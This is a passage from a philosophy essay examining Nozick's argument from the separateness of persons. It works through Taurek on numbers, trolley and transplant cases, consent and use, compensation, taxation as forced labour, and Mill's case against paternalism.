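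Mack thinks Nozick does mean to add that it is reasonable for each person to pursue her own good, and that we respect others as beings who do so when we do not sacrifice them to our ends. On this view, we are not required to promote their ends as we promote our own. This applies the idea of honouring to people with lives to lead, and many readers will find it attractive. But utilitarians think we respect such people by helping as many of them as we can to live well. Mack concedes that Nozick offers suggestive material on this point but no compelling case.

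Nozick calls the argument from separate lives a "promising sketch", and says in his preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. He also argues in a different direction from the five steps. He assumes that morality contains side constraints, asks what best explains them, and answers that it is the distinctness of individuals, understood in a strong sense. From this he derives a particular constraint against aggression. He thinks that someone who rejects that constraint must either reject all side constraints, explain them in some other way, or accept that individuals are distinct and maintain that attacking one of them is compatible with their distinctness.

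This is more persuasive than the five steps for a reader who is already sure that the surgeon may not kill the young man, since it is meant to explain something she believes. It gives a utilitarian no reason to change her mind. Hare, for instance, would reject constraints at the critical level and explain our belief in them by their usefulness. A reader who believes in constraints still has to decide whether the separateness of persons explains them best. She might think the killing is wrong because the surgeon uses the young man, or because the young man refused, rather than because he is a separate person.

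Mack (2009), in *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, tries to supply what is missing. He starts with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that a person deciding what to do may give her own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Suppose she may multiply them by four. If the young man gives up his organs, five people live and one dies, a net gain of four lives. He may count his own life as four, which is just enough to let him refuse. With six patients the net gain would be five, and he would have to volunteer.

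Scheffler doubted that this freedom to refuse implies any protection against other people. The freedom alone would not forbid the surgeon to assure the young man that he had no duty to volunteer and then cut him open. Mack thinks that this would defeat the purpose of the freedom, which was to liberate people from the demands of the greater good. They are not liberated if others may force them to meet those demands. He concludes that anyone who accepts the freedom to refuse should also accept constraints that protect it. Mack himself denies that there is an impersonal good to which people must sometimes sacrifice themselves, so he sets no number of patients at which the freedom or the protection ends.

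This is a good reply to someone who thinks both that the young man may refuse and that the surgeon may kill him. But a utilitarian never granted that he may refuse. And Scheffler could say that the freedom to refuse exists only so that people aren't required to neglect their own lives when they decide how to act. On that view, it doesn't protect a man strapped to an operating table, because he isn't deciding how to act.

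Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is that Scheffler's formula would let a sick woman kill three healthy strangers for their organs, because the net loss would be two lives and her own counts as four. Mack answers that the freedom allows each of us to devote herself, but not other people, to her own ends. If it allowed that too, he adds, each of us would have a right to impose sacrifices on others and they would have a right to resist. His answer seems right, but it assumes that other people are not ours to use, which the argument from separate lives was supposed to explain.

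### Five people or one

If gains and losses in different lives do not balance, we may seem to have no reason to rescue five people rather than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, drew this conclusion. In his example, six people will die unless they get a drug. One, David, needs all of it, and each of the others needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner of the drug should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, unless he had a special tie to one of the six, because that gives everyone an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

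Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. If we tell David to hand it over because five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six would find his own death worse, and none of the five stands to lose more than David does. Taurek thinks that David may therefore keep the drug, and that a friend of David's who owned it could give it to him. If the friend had a duty to prevent the worse outcome, liking David would hardly release him from it. Taurek concludes that there is no such duty, and that an owner who likes all six equally has no reason to favour the five.

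Taurek admits that if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they were worth five times as much to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and the death of five people "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a loss five times greater".

Nagel's point applies here as well. Nobody experiences five deaths, but we can still think that five deaths are worse than one. And David's freedom to keep his drug does not show that the rest of us may ignore the numbers. Taurek also says that if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, then anyone else may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether the rest of us could differ from the man in a way that means we ought to save the life although he need not. The obvious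 difference is that the arm is his. We let people favour themselves when they have a great deal to lose, and a bystander has nothing to lose.

Tossing a coin also gives an odd result when it turns out that more people could be saved. Suppose that David and Ben each seem to need all of a drug, and its owner is about to toss a coin. She then discovers that Ben needs only a fifth of it and that four others could share the rest. On Taurek's view, this discovery should not change what she does. He can say that each of the four now has an even chance of living. But she would have tossed the coin without them, and each of the four could complain that the possibility of saving his life did not affect her decision.

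Nozick might seem committed to tossing the coin too. If no life can be outweighed by others, then the death of five people is no worse than the death of one. This would be awkward even for his minimal state. Suppose its police have one car and hear that a gunman is about to kill one person in the north of the city and another is about to kill five in the south. The police violate nobody's rights whichever way they drive, but surely they should drive south.

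A follower of Nozick can reply that the ban on sacrifice covers only losses that one person imposes on another. The police take nothing from the person in the north, whereas the surgeon takes the young man's heart. Nozick's side constraints leave the police free to try to save as many lives as possible. He does not say that anyone must do so, so he would not have to criticise the owner of the drug for giving it to David. He could still agree that it would be better if the five lived.

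But this reply limits only the conclusion of the argument. The premise that no life can be outweighed by others applies equally to losses we impose and losses we fail to prevent. Dufner (2011), in *Does the "Separateness of Persons" support Moderate Moral Side Constraints?*, argues that libertarians must therefore choose between two unwelcome positions. If they say that the separateness of persons forbids adding up losses, they must accept that Taurek is right about the drug. If they allow losses to be added up in rescues but say that each person must take special care not to violate rights, they need a reason for giving a person's own acts this importance. Dufner does not think that the separateness of persons provides one, since the five are separate persons too.

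It seems better to give up the premise. We can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still hold that the surgeon may not kill the young man to prevent them. Taurek's own remarks about David show that the ban does not depend on refusing to add up deaths. He says that if the five attacked David and took his drug, they would be murderers, because none of them has a claim to it. Someone who thinks that numbers matter in rescues can say the same. But the ban then rests on David's claim to his drug and the young man's claim to his body, and we need to know what about people gives them such claims.

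### Plans and the meaning of life

Having a separate life cannot be enough to justify the ban. A cow also has only one life, and it gets nothing back when a farmer kills it for food. Yet most people who think it would be wrong to treat a human being this way do not think equally strict constraints protect cows. Nozick therefore asks which characteristics of persons constrain how others may treat them, and why.

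Nozick considers several traditional candidates for the trait that limits how others may treat a being, including self-consciousness, rationality, free will and the ability to act on moral principles. None of them seems sufficient by itself. It is not clear why a being's intelligence should limit what others may do to it. If a creature could make only one free choice in its life, between flavours of ice cream, and would immediately forget it, we might not have a strong reason to let it choose. And a being's ability to limit its own conduct does not establish which limits others should observe towards it.

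Nozick thinks these characteristics are more impressive in combination, especially if we add the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. He asks us to imagine that we forgot each night what had happened that day. Even if someone happened to resume each morning where he had left off, so that his days fitted a coherent plan, he would not be living the kind of life a person lives by making such a plan and carrying it out.

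Nozick conjectures that the reason not to interfere with a person who is shaping his life has to do with the meaning of life. He finds it insufficient to say that we might learn from watching how the person's life turns out. On this view, a person gives meaning to his life by shaping it according to an overall plan, and only a being who can do this can have a meaningful life or strive for one. If the young man in Transplant is saving up to open a restaurant, the surgeon destroys 40 pleasant years and also ends something he was making of his life.

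But the five patients may have plans too. If the surgeon kills the young man, five people can go on giving meaning to their lives instead of one. Nozick sees the problem and asks why we should not replace "happiness" with "meaningfulness" in utilitarian theory and maximise the total. He does not answer, but says he hopes to take up these questions on another occasion.

Bader (2010), in *Robert Nozick*, answers on Nozick's behalf that we must respect people's choices because they are agents whose lives can have meaning. Rights are not a means to living meaningful lives. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Bader writes that "we have to let them decide how to live their lives". Scheffler, in an objection described in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, argued that if the point of rights is to enable people to seek meaning, then people need resources as well as freedom,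 and those who lack resources should have a right to them. Bader can reply that this is not the point of rights, so no such right follows from it.

Bader makes Nozick's position consistent. On his account, the capacity for a meaningful life marks out those whose choices we must respect, and is not a quantity for us to increase, as happiness is for utilitarians. But he does not explain, at least in this passage, why we should respond to the capacity in this way. A utilitarian could agree that nobody can give meaning to another person's life by taking over his decisions, and still want as many people as possible to be alive and deciding for themselves. To rule out killing the young man so that the other five can carry on, Bader has to assume that respecting one person's choices comes before preserving five people's opportunities to choose. Nozick would accept this assumption, but it is very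 close to the side constraint that the capacity was supposed to explain.

Resting constraints on a valuable capacity raises another difficulty. Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development as children and say that they then pass through fourteen more. They cannot explain these later stages to us, but they are sure that they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities. We might protest that nobody may sacrifice a person for any purpose. Or we might believe only that nobody may sacrifice a person for the sake of other beings at the same level, in which case the visitors could be right. Nozick points out that these two views have the same implications in every case human beings have actually faced, so we cannot tell from our judgements about ordinary cases which view we hold. If the ability to plan a life raises us above cows, a greater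 ability might raise the visitors above us. The fact that each of us has only one life would count against their sacrificing us, but it would also count against our sacrificing a cow.

### Nozick after 1974

Nozick never developed the political philosophy of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) further or replied to its many critics, and in *The Examined Life* (1989) he seemed to abandon parts of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the apparent change came from his idea of symbolic utility, roughly the value an act has because of what it stands for. Someone who thinks this way might support taxes to help the poor partly because of what citizens express by paying for such help together. In 1974, Nozick would have objected that the state was forcing some people to serve others.

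He later played down the change. In his introduction to *Socratic Puzzles* (1997) he wrote only that he had expressed "reservations about some of the views" in the earlier book. In *An Interview with Robert Nozick*, the writer Julian Sanchez (2001) asked him about *Invariances*, the last book he published before his death, and suggested that its account of ethics, with an emphasis on evolution, looked very different from the Kantian tone of 1974. Nozick insisted that rumours of his "deviation (or apostasy!) from libertarianism were much exaggerated", and pointed to the book's chapter on ethics as evidence.

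That chapter divides ethics into layers. The first is the ethics of respect, which consists of negative rights. Nozick writes that all any society should coercively demand is "adherence to the ethics of respect", so nobody may force people to live up to the further layers.

Boaheng and Cooper argue in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?* that some of Nozick's later work is inconsistent with allowing the state to enforce only negative rights, despite what he said at the end of his life. One interpretation they explore draws on his early footnote about "catastrophic moral horror", which they read as acknowledging that people may sometimes violate the ethics of respect.

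The layers help answer a common complaint that Nozick seems to care more about the young man's rights than about the five people who are dying. In *Invariances*, leaving other people alone is the part of ethics that others may enforce, but it need not be all of ethics. If the young man could safely spare a kidney and refused without even considering it, Nozick could say that he had fallen short of a higher layer of ethics than respect, but that the surgeon must still let him go home.

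## Is the sacrificed person wronged by the loss, by being used or by not having consented?

Nozick admits on page 34 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that his argument from separate lives does not rule out paternalism, so it does not forbid the doctor in Refusal from treating the woman by force. He only hints at what else a ban on paternalism would need, saying that we should attend to the fact that each individual has "his own life to lead".

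The gap exists because the argument is about uncompensated losses. Nothing compensates Rosa for the piece of her tooth, but Tom's filling leaves him better off, and the woman in Refusal is in Tom's position. Even if she finds the treatment as bad as losing a year of life, she gains 40 years from it, so she is still 39 years better off. Her complaint, if she has one, is that the doctor overrode her decision about her own body, and she could make that complaint however well she felt afterwards.

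A person who complains of an uncompensated loss is complaining about her welfare, and compensating her can answer the complaint. If she complains that she did not consent, her complaint is about her wishes. A later benefit may make her less angry, but it does not change the fact that she was sacrificed without her permission.

Nozick does not separate these complaints. In the paragraph where he denies that there is a social entity, he objects within a few lines that we would be using a person for the benefit of others, that the person gets no greater good in return, and that nobody is "entitled to force this upon him". All three objections apply to the surgeon in Transplant, so the case cannot show whether loss, use or missing consent explains why she may not operate.

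### Six cases

One objection to sacrificing a person is that she is left worse off for the sake of others and nothing makes up for her loss. Another is that the act uses her, her body or her property for somebody else's purpose. A rough test for use is whether the plan would fail if she and her belongings were not there. A third objection is that she did not consent.

Nozick would not separate use from consent so sharply. He thinks a seller who dislikes what a buyer will do with her goods is not merely a means in that respect, as long as she gains enough to go through with the sale. But if she would have refused had she known the buyer's plans, he thinks she is being used as a means, however good the price. That makes consent part of what "use" means, so we could not ask which of the two matters.

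Transplant can be compared with five other cases. In Trolley, a bystander turns a runaway tram away from five people and onto one. In Forced Exchange, a café owner takes Lena's piano while she is out. Losing it lowers her welfare by 10 units, and the money he leaves raises it by 12. In Volunteer, a sailor offers to stay below and close a valve in a flooding ship. The captain accepts, the sailor drowns and five others live. In Sleeper, a medical student practises an intimate examination on a sleeping patient who has not agreed to it, comes to no harm and never finds out. In Tax, a government takes part of the income of rich people, some of whom object, to feed and house the poor.

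| Case | Uncompensated loss? | Use? | Consent missing? | Does it seem wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trolley | Yes | No | Yes | Most people say no |
| Forced Exchange | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though much less so |
| Volunteer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sleeper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax | Yes | Disputed | Yes, from those who object | Most people say no |

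The last column gives what most people would probably say, though we have large surveys only for Trolley. The objection about loss matches these opinions poorly, since it condemns Trolley, Volunteer and Tax, which most people accept, but doesn't condemn Forced Exchange or Sleeper. The objection about consent condemns Trolley and Tax. The objection about use condemns Volunteer, since the captain needs the sailor as much as the surgeon needs the young man. But someone who objects only to using people without their consent agrees with common opinion about every case except perhaps Tax.

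Counting verdicts in this way settles little, because a different set of cases would give different scores and common opinion may be mistaken. Trolley is the most important case because it resembles Transplant so closely.

### The trolley

In Foot's original case, as Thomson retells it, the driver of a trolley sees five workmen on the track ahead and finds that his brakes have failed. He can steer onto a spur, where one workman cannot get out of the way. In the version most people now discuss, a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto the spur.

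If each of the six workmen has 40 years to lose, the figures are the same as in Transplant, 200 against 40, and neither the man on the spur nor the young man has agreed to die. So neither loss nor lack of consent can explain why the bystander may turn the trolley if the surgeon may not operate. Being used can explain it, because the surgeon's plan would fail if the young man escaped from the operating theatre, whereas if the man on the spur jumped clear, the five would still live and the bystander would be delighted.

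Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people to three such cases. The participants were visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered a "classic" mode in ten languages. They saw the cases in random order, with pictures of the two possible outcomes, and chose what a man standing near the track should do. The researchers included only people who answered all three questions, from countries with at least 200 such participants.

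Switch is the ordinary trolley case. In Footbridge, the man can push a large person off a bridge, and the body will stop the trolley. In Loop, he can turn the trolley onto another track, where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. The percentages are averages across countries.

| Case | Does the plan need the one person's body? | Does anyone push him? | Would sacrifice the one |
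|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

In all 42 countries, support was highest in Switch, lower in Loop and lowest in Footbridge. One person dies in every case and nobody asks him first, so something other than loss or consent must produce the differences. Support falls by 9 points when the plan needs the one person's body, and by another 21 when someone also has to push him. This is awkward for the view that use is the main thing wrong in Footbridge. But as Awad and colleagues note, many people find it hard to decide whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen, which may be why Loop looks so much like Switch to them. It is also hard to believe that pushing matters much in itself, since a surgeon who killed the young man by pressing a button would surely be no better than one who used a knife.

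Another limit of the survey is that, by the researchers' estimate, a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. Acceptance was also lower in countries where people find it harder to form new relationships, perhaps because they have more to lose there by seeming untrustworthy. The percentages may therefore partly reflect social pressure. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, also found high acceptance of killing one to save five, so the result is not limited to people who take moral quizzes online. But the 42-country survey included no version in which the person sacrificed agrees or refuses, and participants judged what the man should do, not whether the person who dies would have a complaint against him.

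*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) explains the wrong in terms of consent. The man on the bridge could agree to die for the five if the bystander asked him, and so could the person whose organs the doctor needs. Each has a strong obligation to preserve his own life, so refusing would not make him a moral monster who had lost the right to decide for himself. Going ahead without his consent violates his autonomy, and this harm may be serious enough that we have to let the five die.

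The explanation is attractive, but the difference between the cases doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone can ask the victim. Pushing the man off the bridge seems just as bad if he is asleep. If the workman on the spur has a radio and begs the bystander to leave the switch alone, it is not obvious that she must, since the other five would beg her to throw it. Whether the victim's permission was needed seems to matter more. The man on the bridge has the authority to decide whether his body is used to stop the trolley, but it is less clear that the workman has similar authority over where the trolley goes, even though diverting it will kill him.

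Thomson later changed her mind about the trolley. Oxford University Press's summary of her paper *Turning the Trolley* (2008) describes a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto herself. Thomson thought that the bystander need not do this, but that if she won't give up her own life for the rescue, she may not take the workman's. She then extended this to a bystander who has no way of sacrificing herself. According to Shaver's *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), she came to believe that we had been wrong to think that the bystander may turn the trolley. If so, nobody has to explain why turning the trolley differs from killing someone to save five. The workman's complaint is the same as the young man's, and the lack of consent may be enough to explain both.

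But the bystander may spare herself only because people may give their own lives special weight. The workman and the five are all strangers to her, so she has no such reason to spare him rather than them. Parfit made much the same point against Taurek, using the example of a man who may save his own arm. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that Thomson's later view is mistaken, and Kamm defends a position that Thomson held earlier.

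Even if Thomson was right the first time, using people is not the only way to wrong them. Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release fumes that would kill another patient, who could not be moved. The doctors do not need that patient, and they would be glad if he survived. Foot still thought they must not make the gas. Perhaps it matters that they would create a new danger, while the bystander diverts an existing one. So the young man can object that the surgeon uses him without his consent, but other victims may need a different objection.

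### Volunteers

The sailor who stays to close the valve loses as much as the young man in Transplant, and the captain uses him. Yet the captain does not wrong him, because the sailor offered. Nozick writes, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings," where the border is the line around a person set by her rights.

Some volunteers may not really lose by their sacrifice, because they wanted above all to save their shipmates. But this sailor may have wanted to go home, and may have stayed only because he was nearest the valve and thought it was his duty. He is then much worse off for the sake of other people, and he still has no complaint against the captain. Someone who thinks that loss is what matters can't explain this by saying that he did not really lose.

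He would have one if the captain had sent him to check the valve without mentioning that the room was about to flood. He would have agreed to check the valve, but not to what the captain was doing. Nozick's remark about the seller who does not know the buyer's plans seems right here.

Nozick thinks a person may let someone else do anything to him unless he has acquired an obligation to a third party not to allow it. Locke thought that nobody has a right to kill himself, so nobody can give another person permission to kill him. He would therefore forbid the surgeon to operate even if the young man in Transplant volunteered. A hospital might have good reason to refuse such offers, because it can be hard to tell whether a patient is depressed or under pressure. That is a reason to doubt that he has really consented, but it doesn't show that his consent would make no difference.

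So far, using people without their consent looks like the best account of what the surgeon does wrong. But this account depends on what belongs to a person. A woman on a beach might move her chair into the shadow of a large man who is asleep. She uses him without his permission, but he has no complaint, because the shadow is not his to grant or refuse. Nozick asks whether we use an attractive person as a means when we enjoy watching her go by, and leaves the question to moral philosophy. He says political philosophy deals only with certain ways of using people, chiefly physical aggression. The young man's heart is plainly his own, but it is harder to say what else belongs to people in this way.

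### Paying for what one takes

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting what belongs to someone, using terms Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless the owner agrees to a price, while under a liability rule, anyone may take it if they pay what a court decides it was worth. Lena's piano is protected by a property rule, so the café owner should have waited for her to come home. If only uncompensated losses wronged people, a liability rule would protect them completely.

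Nozick takes up this choice in his fourth chapter, where he asks why we should forbid any act if the person who does it will compensate the victim in full. One of his answers is that full compensation would give all the benefit of the exchange to the taker. Suppose the café owner would have paid up to 50 for the piano and Lena would have accepted anything over 10. The exchange creates a gain of 40 to divide. By leaving 12, the café owner keeps 38 of it and gives Lena 2. If they had bargained, they might have settled on a price of 30.

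This gives Lena a complaint about welfare that the table of cases leaves out. She is better off than before, but worse off than she would have been if the café owner had asked. That complaint disappears if he leaves exactly the amount she would have bargained for. Nozick calls this market compensation and says that the best way to discover the amount is to let the two of them negotiate. But even if he guessed it correctly, Lena could still object that the piano was hers and that she had not decided to sell it.

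Nozick's other main answer concerns fear. If a man slips, breaks his arm and wins $2,000 in court, we may think him lucky. But if someone tells us that he may break our arm next month and will pay us $2,000 if he does, we will spend the month afraid. The people he threatens but never injures will also be afraid, and nobody will compensate them. We wouldn't feel this fear if he said that he might borrow our car and pay for the inconvenience. Nozick wonders whether the argument from fear is "too utilitarian", and a utilitarian could use it. It is a good reason to forbid assaults in general, but it doesn't explain what is wrong in Sleeper if the examination remains secret and nobody has heard of such things happening.

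On page 71 he adds that a system of crossing people's boundaries and then paying them "embodies the use of persons as means". But he also says that punishing every crossing without prior consent would be too strict. Some crossings are accidents, and in other cases it is impossible, or extremely expensive, to find the person and get her permission. One of his examples is a man spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence and abstinence from business. Suppose firefighters need the water in this man's pond. Nozick seems willing to let them take it and pay him later, if the benefit is great enough and people do not live in fear of such things. He admits that he has not found a precise principle.

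This is hard to reconcile with the remark on page 71. The firefighters use the man's property without his consent, even though they pay him afterwards and he would probably have agreed if they had reached him. Nozick does insist that something other than the owner's refusal must prevent them from getting permission. So he appears to hold that we may sometimes act without a person's consent but not against her expressed wishes. That view is reasonable, but it is weaker than a ban on using people without their consent.

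He seems to drop even this condition when he discusses risk. Suppose that we forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He might never have harmed anyone, and he must now pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick says that we may restrict him against his wishes as long as we compensate him for the disadvantage. If we needed his agreement, the man could charge us for not endangering us, and we would be paying only for safety that we would have had if he had never existed. Nozick relies on this reasoning when he argues that a minimal state may stop people from enforcing their own rights by risky methods.

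The rule about driving conflicts with the idea that every imposition requires consent, but not with a ban on using people without their consent, because we do not use the man when we keep him off the road. The workman on the spur is not used either.

None of this helps the surgeon, because she cannot compensate a dead man. Nozick points out that a rule allowing an injury only with compensation in effect forbids any injury that nobody can compensate. But the bystander cannot compensate the workman either, so Nozick's position in chapter 4 appears to forbid turning the trolley as well as killing the young man, unless five deaths count as a catastrophe.

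### Taxation

Nozick thinks that taxing people's earnings is "on a par with forced labor". If Priya works 40 hours a week and the government takes an eighth of her pay for the poor, she works five of those hours for them. Most people would object to a law that made her work five extra hours a week for the needy, and Nozick asks why they do not object to the tax.

One reply is that the tax leaves Priya free to choose her job. Nozick answers that forced labour could also come with a choice of two jobs, or three, or more. Another reply is that she could avoid the tax by earning only enough for her basic needs, if the government taxes nothing below that level. Nozick finds this strange, coming from people who usually think that someone is forced to do a thing whenever the alternatives are much worse. He also compares a man who loves sunsets, and needs no extra money to enjoy them, with one who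 loves films and must earn the price of a ticket. He asks why the state may seize the film-lover's wages to help the poor if it may not seize the sunset-lover's free time. He concludes that redistribution gives other people a property right in the person taxed, which makes each of them "a part-owner".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1979), in *Between Utility and Rights*, thought that Nozick's argument relied mostly on this kind of language. Nozick says that taxes "sacrifice" people and treat them as "resources", but these words fit the surgeon much better than the tax collector. Hart asks how taking some of a man's income can be put in the same class as killing him or removing a vital organ. If Priya's earnings are taxed, she can still decide whether to work and what to do. Like Nagel, Hart thinks that one person's relief from great suffering can outweigh another's small loss even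 if there is no social entity.

Hart is surely right about the size of the burden. But his point answers an objection about loss, and Nozick can reply that his objection was not about loss. The student in Sleeper should not have done what she did, even though it imposed no burden.

A better reply begins with Nozick's explanation of why the tax counts as forcing, which is that other people limit Priya's choices by threatening force "in violation of a side constraint against aggression". He is assuming that all her income belongs to her, as her kidneys do. If the poor have a claim to part of it, collecting that part is no more aggressive than collecting a debt. Nozick does have a theory of property, on which people own whatever they have justly acquired or received by voluntary transfer. He needs that theory to show that Priya owns every pound she earns, because neither her having a separate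 life nor the comparison with forced labour shows it.

In a passage that *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend utilitarianism by arguing that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need must accept that we may sometimes impose a loss on one person to benefit another. Chappell and Meissner add that morality may require us to bear losses for others, and that nobody needs a veto over losses that it would be wrong to refuse.

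Given this argument, hardly anyone but a libertarian can go on believing that an uncompensated loss is always a wrong. But it does little to justify the killing in Transplant. Someone can support the tax and condemn the surgeon because the surgeon takes a man's heart, or because the rich lose little while the young man loses everything. Unless we are already utilitarians, we probably don't think that the young man has a duty to die for the five, so the point about vetoes does not remove his veto.

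In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Thomson considers how strong property rights are. She imagines that a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on your back porch. You cannot be reached. Thomson thinks we may break open the box and give the child the drug. In her terms, we infringe your rights, because you have a right that we not do this, but we do not violate them, because we do not act wrongly. She thinks you did have these rights, since we must afterwards offer to pay some of the cost.

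If we instead reach you by telephone and you say no, we would be acting against your wishes as well as without your consent, which seems more troubling. For Thomson, whether we may still act depends on what the things are worth to you. If snapping your toothpick would save a life, we may snap it whatever you say. If the box and the drug matter immensely to you, and for no morally suspect reason, she thinks we must leave them alone, although she sympathises with people who disagree. She suggests that a right is more stringent, or harder to override, the more its holder values what it protects.

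Thomson thinks that we may sometimes take from one person, against his wishes, what another needs to live, and she sees no objection to calling this a tax when a government does it. She also considers a state of eleven people in which one will die without a drug. Eight of the others want to save him and could, but they would be left with barely enough for themselves. The remaining two have plenty and refuse to give any. Nozick could ask why the eight may take from the two when they can save the man themselves. Thomson finds this question difficult. If one of the eight changed his mind, the other seven could not save the man alone, and they may then take from the two. The eight would therefore gain by drawing straws to choose one of them to pretend he had changed his mind.

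Thomson answers that it would be indecent for a community to let a member die when it could save him without burdening anyone much. Saving him is therefore a task for all of them, and they should share the burden fairly. For the same reason, we owe you only enough compensation for the drug on your porch to leave you bearing the same share as the rest of us. Thomson applies this to things people need, and says that taxing the rich merely to reduce inequality is a wholly different matter.

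Thomson's suggestion about stringency gives loss a role again, because loss helps explain how much it takes to override a complaint, even though it doesn't explain why Lena or the sleeping patient has one. The suggestion needs limits, because a miser who cannot bear to part with money should not have a stronger right against taxation than a generous person with the same income. Thomson says she would allow for irrational and immorally instilled preferences. With that proviso, her suggestion explains why Priya's right to an eighth of her pay is so much weaker than the young man's right to his heart. But the workman on the spur values his life as much as the young man values his, so if the bystander may turn the trolley, it can't be because the workman's right to life is weaker.

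## May a person's wishes be overridden for her own good?

In Refusal, the woman who declines treatment would herself gain 40 years from it, so the doctor does not have to compare one person's gains with another's losses. Suppose that she has no children or debts, that treating her would leave nobody else worse off, and that she understands exactly what she is giving up. A utilitarian then has only her welfare to consider. She would clearly be better off with the treatment, and the only reason against giving it is that she has refused.

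Nozick thinks this settles the matter. On his "nonpaternalistic position", only an obligation to a third party can limit what the woman may do to herself or let others do to her. If she had agreed to be the only radio operator on a ship that sails next week, the crew might have a complaint when she refused treatment, but her doctor would not, because she never promised him that she would stay alive.

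Nozick offers little argument against overriding a person's wishes for her own good. His ban on sacrificing one person for another does not cover this case, and when he states his position on paternalism, he only invites readers who disagree to apply the rest of the chapter to the acts on which they agree with him. He comes closest to an argument when he compares individuals with nations. People often hold that one nation may not attack another, and Nozick asks why individuals should have less protection than nations do. If anything, he thinks, they should have more, because outsiders may sometimes have to enter a country to protect some of its people, but a person does not have other people inside her who might need protecting.

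One might reply that she does contain someone of this kind, her later self. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. If Fatima is 25 now, Fatima at 50 will have to live with the result. But a critic who accepts the separateness of persons must treat the two as one person with one life, which is why we think it sensible for her to go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later.

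The comparison with nations has a different weakness. One good reason not to invade a country to improve it is that invaders usually make things worse. If that is the main reason, the comparison does not show that overriding the woman's wishes in Refusal would be wrong, because the doctor would make her life better.

### Mill's case for liberty

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill made the most famous argument against paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use force against a competent adult only to stop him from harming other people. The adult's own good, whether bodily or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". We may reason with him, plead with him or avoid his company, but not compel him. Mill would still allow society to punish people who fail in their duties to others, such as a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family or a policeman who is drunk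 on duty.

Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, uses Mill's distinction between a person's interests and her preferences to explain why other people's disapproval does not count as harm. Neighbours who would prefer a woman to live differently have suffered no damage to their interests. But the distinction also implies that she may prefer something that is against her own interests, and Mill then needs a reason for leaving her alone. He can't appeal to a basic right, because he regards utility as "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions".

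Mill's text contains at least three such reasons. One, which he calls the strongest argument against interfering with purely personal conduct, concerns knowledge. When a majority outlaws theft, its members are judging their own interests, since they know what it would be like for them if people could steal. But a majority that makes a law about how a minority should worship or amuse itself is judging what is good for other people, and often it consults only its own distaste. Mill thinks it is then "quite as likely to be wrong as right". His examples include Spain, where the law allowed only Catholic worship, and the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were strong enough.

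Another reason to let people make their own choices, including some bad ones, is that they get better at choosing. Mill says he means utility in the largest sense, based on our permanent interests as "progressive" beings, and in his chapter on individuality he compares our powers of judgement to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. He adds that society has each person's whole childhood to teach her prudence, and that vigorous adults will rebel if it keeps treating them as children.

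The last reason is the one people quote: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." A person who is sovereign in this sense has the right to decide for himself even when he decides badly.

These reasons lead to different conclusions when we know that someone is making a mistake. The argument from knowledge then supports a general rule against overriding people's wishes. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors override any refusal they think foolish, and they do this ten times a year. In seven cases they are right, and each patient gains 5 units of welfare. In the other three they have misjudged what life after treatment will be like for the patient, and she loses 15. The doctors have done 35 units of good and 45 of harm, so a utilitarian should withdraw their permission, although they were right more often than not. But if they could tell for certain that a patient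 was one of the seven, as we have stipulated the doctor can in Refusal, the argument would give them no reason to leave her alone.

The argument from development has some force in Fatima's case, since she may never learn to look after herself if a friend hides her car keys before every concert. In Refusal, however, it favours treatment, because the woman cannot develop if she dies, and treatment would give her 40 more years in which to make choices.

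Mill reasons in much this way about slavery. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he says that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave, because the seller gives up all his later liberty in one act. Nozick thought that a free system would allow the sale. Mill seems to be promoting liberty, by refusing to give effect to one choice so that a person can make many others, while Nozick honours the one choice. If Mill's reason is good, it seems to apply to the woman in Refusal too, since she gives up all her later choices in one act. Mill could answer that declining to enforce a contract is much milder than sedating someone and operating on her. That is true, but it shows only that the doctor needs a stronger reason than the judge, and 40 years of life is a strong reason.

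So of Mill's three reasons, only sovereignty clearly protects her. A utilitarian can say that we should treat people as sovereign over themselves because they are generally better off when we do. But on that view, a person's sovereignty ends when respecting it is known to do more harm than good, unless sticking to the rule has some further benefit.

### Care and respect

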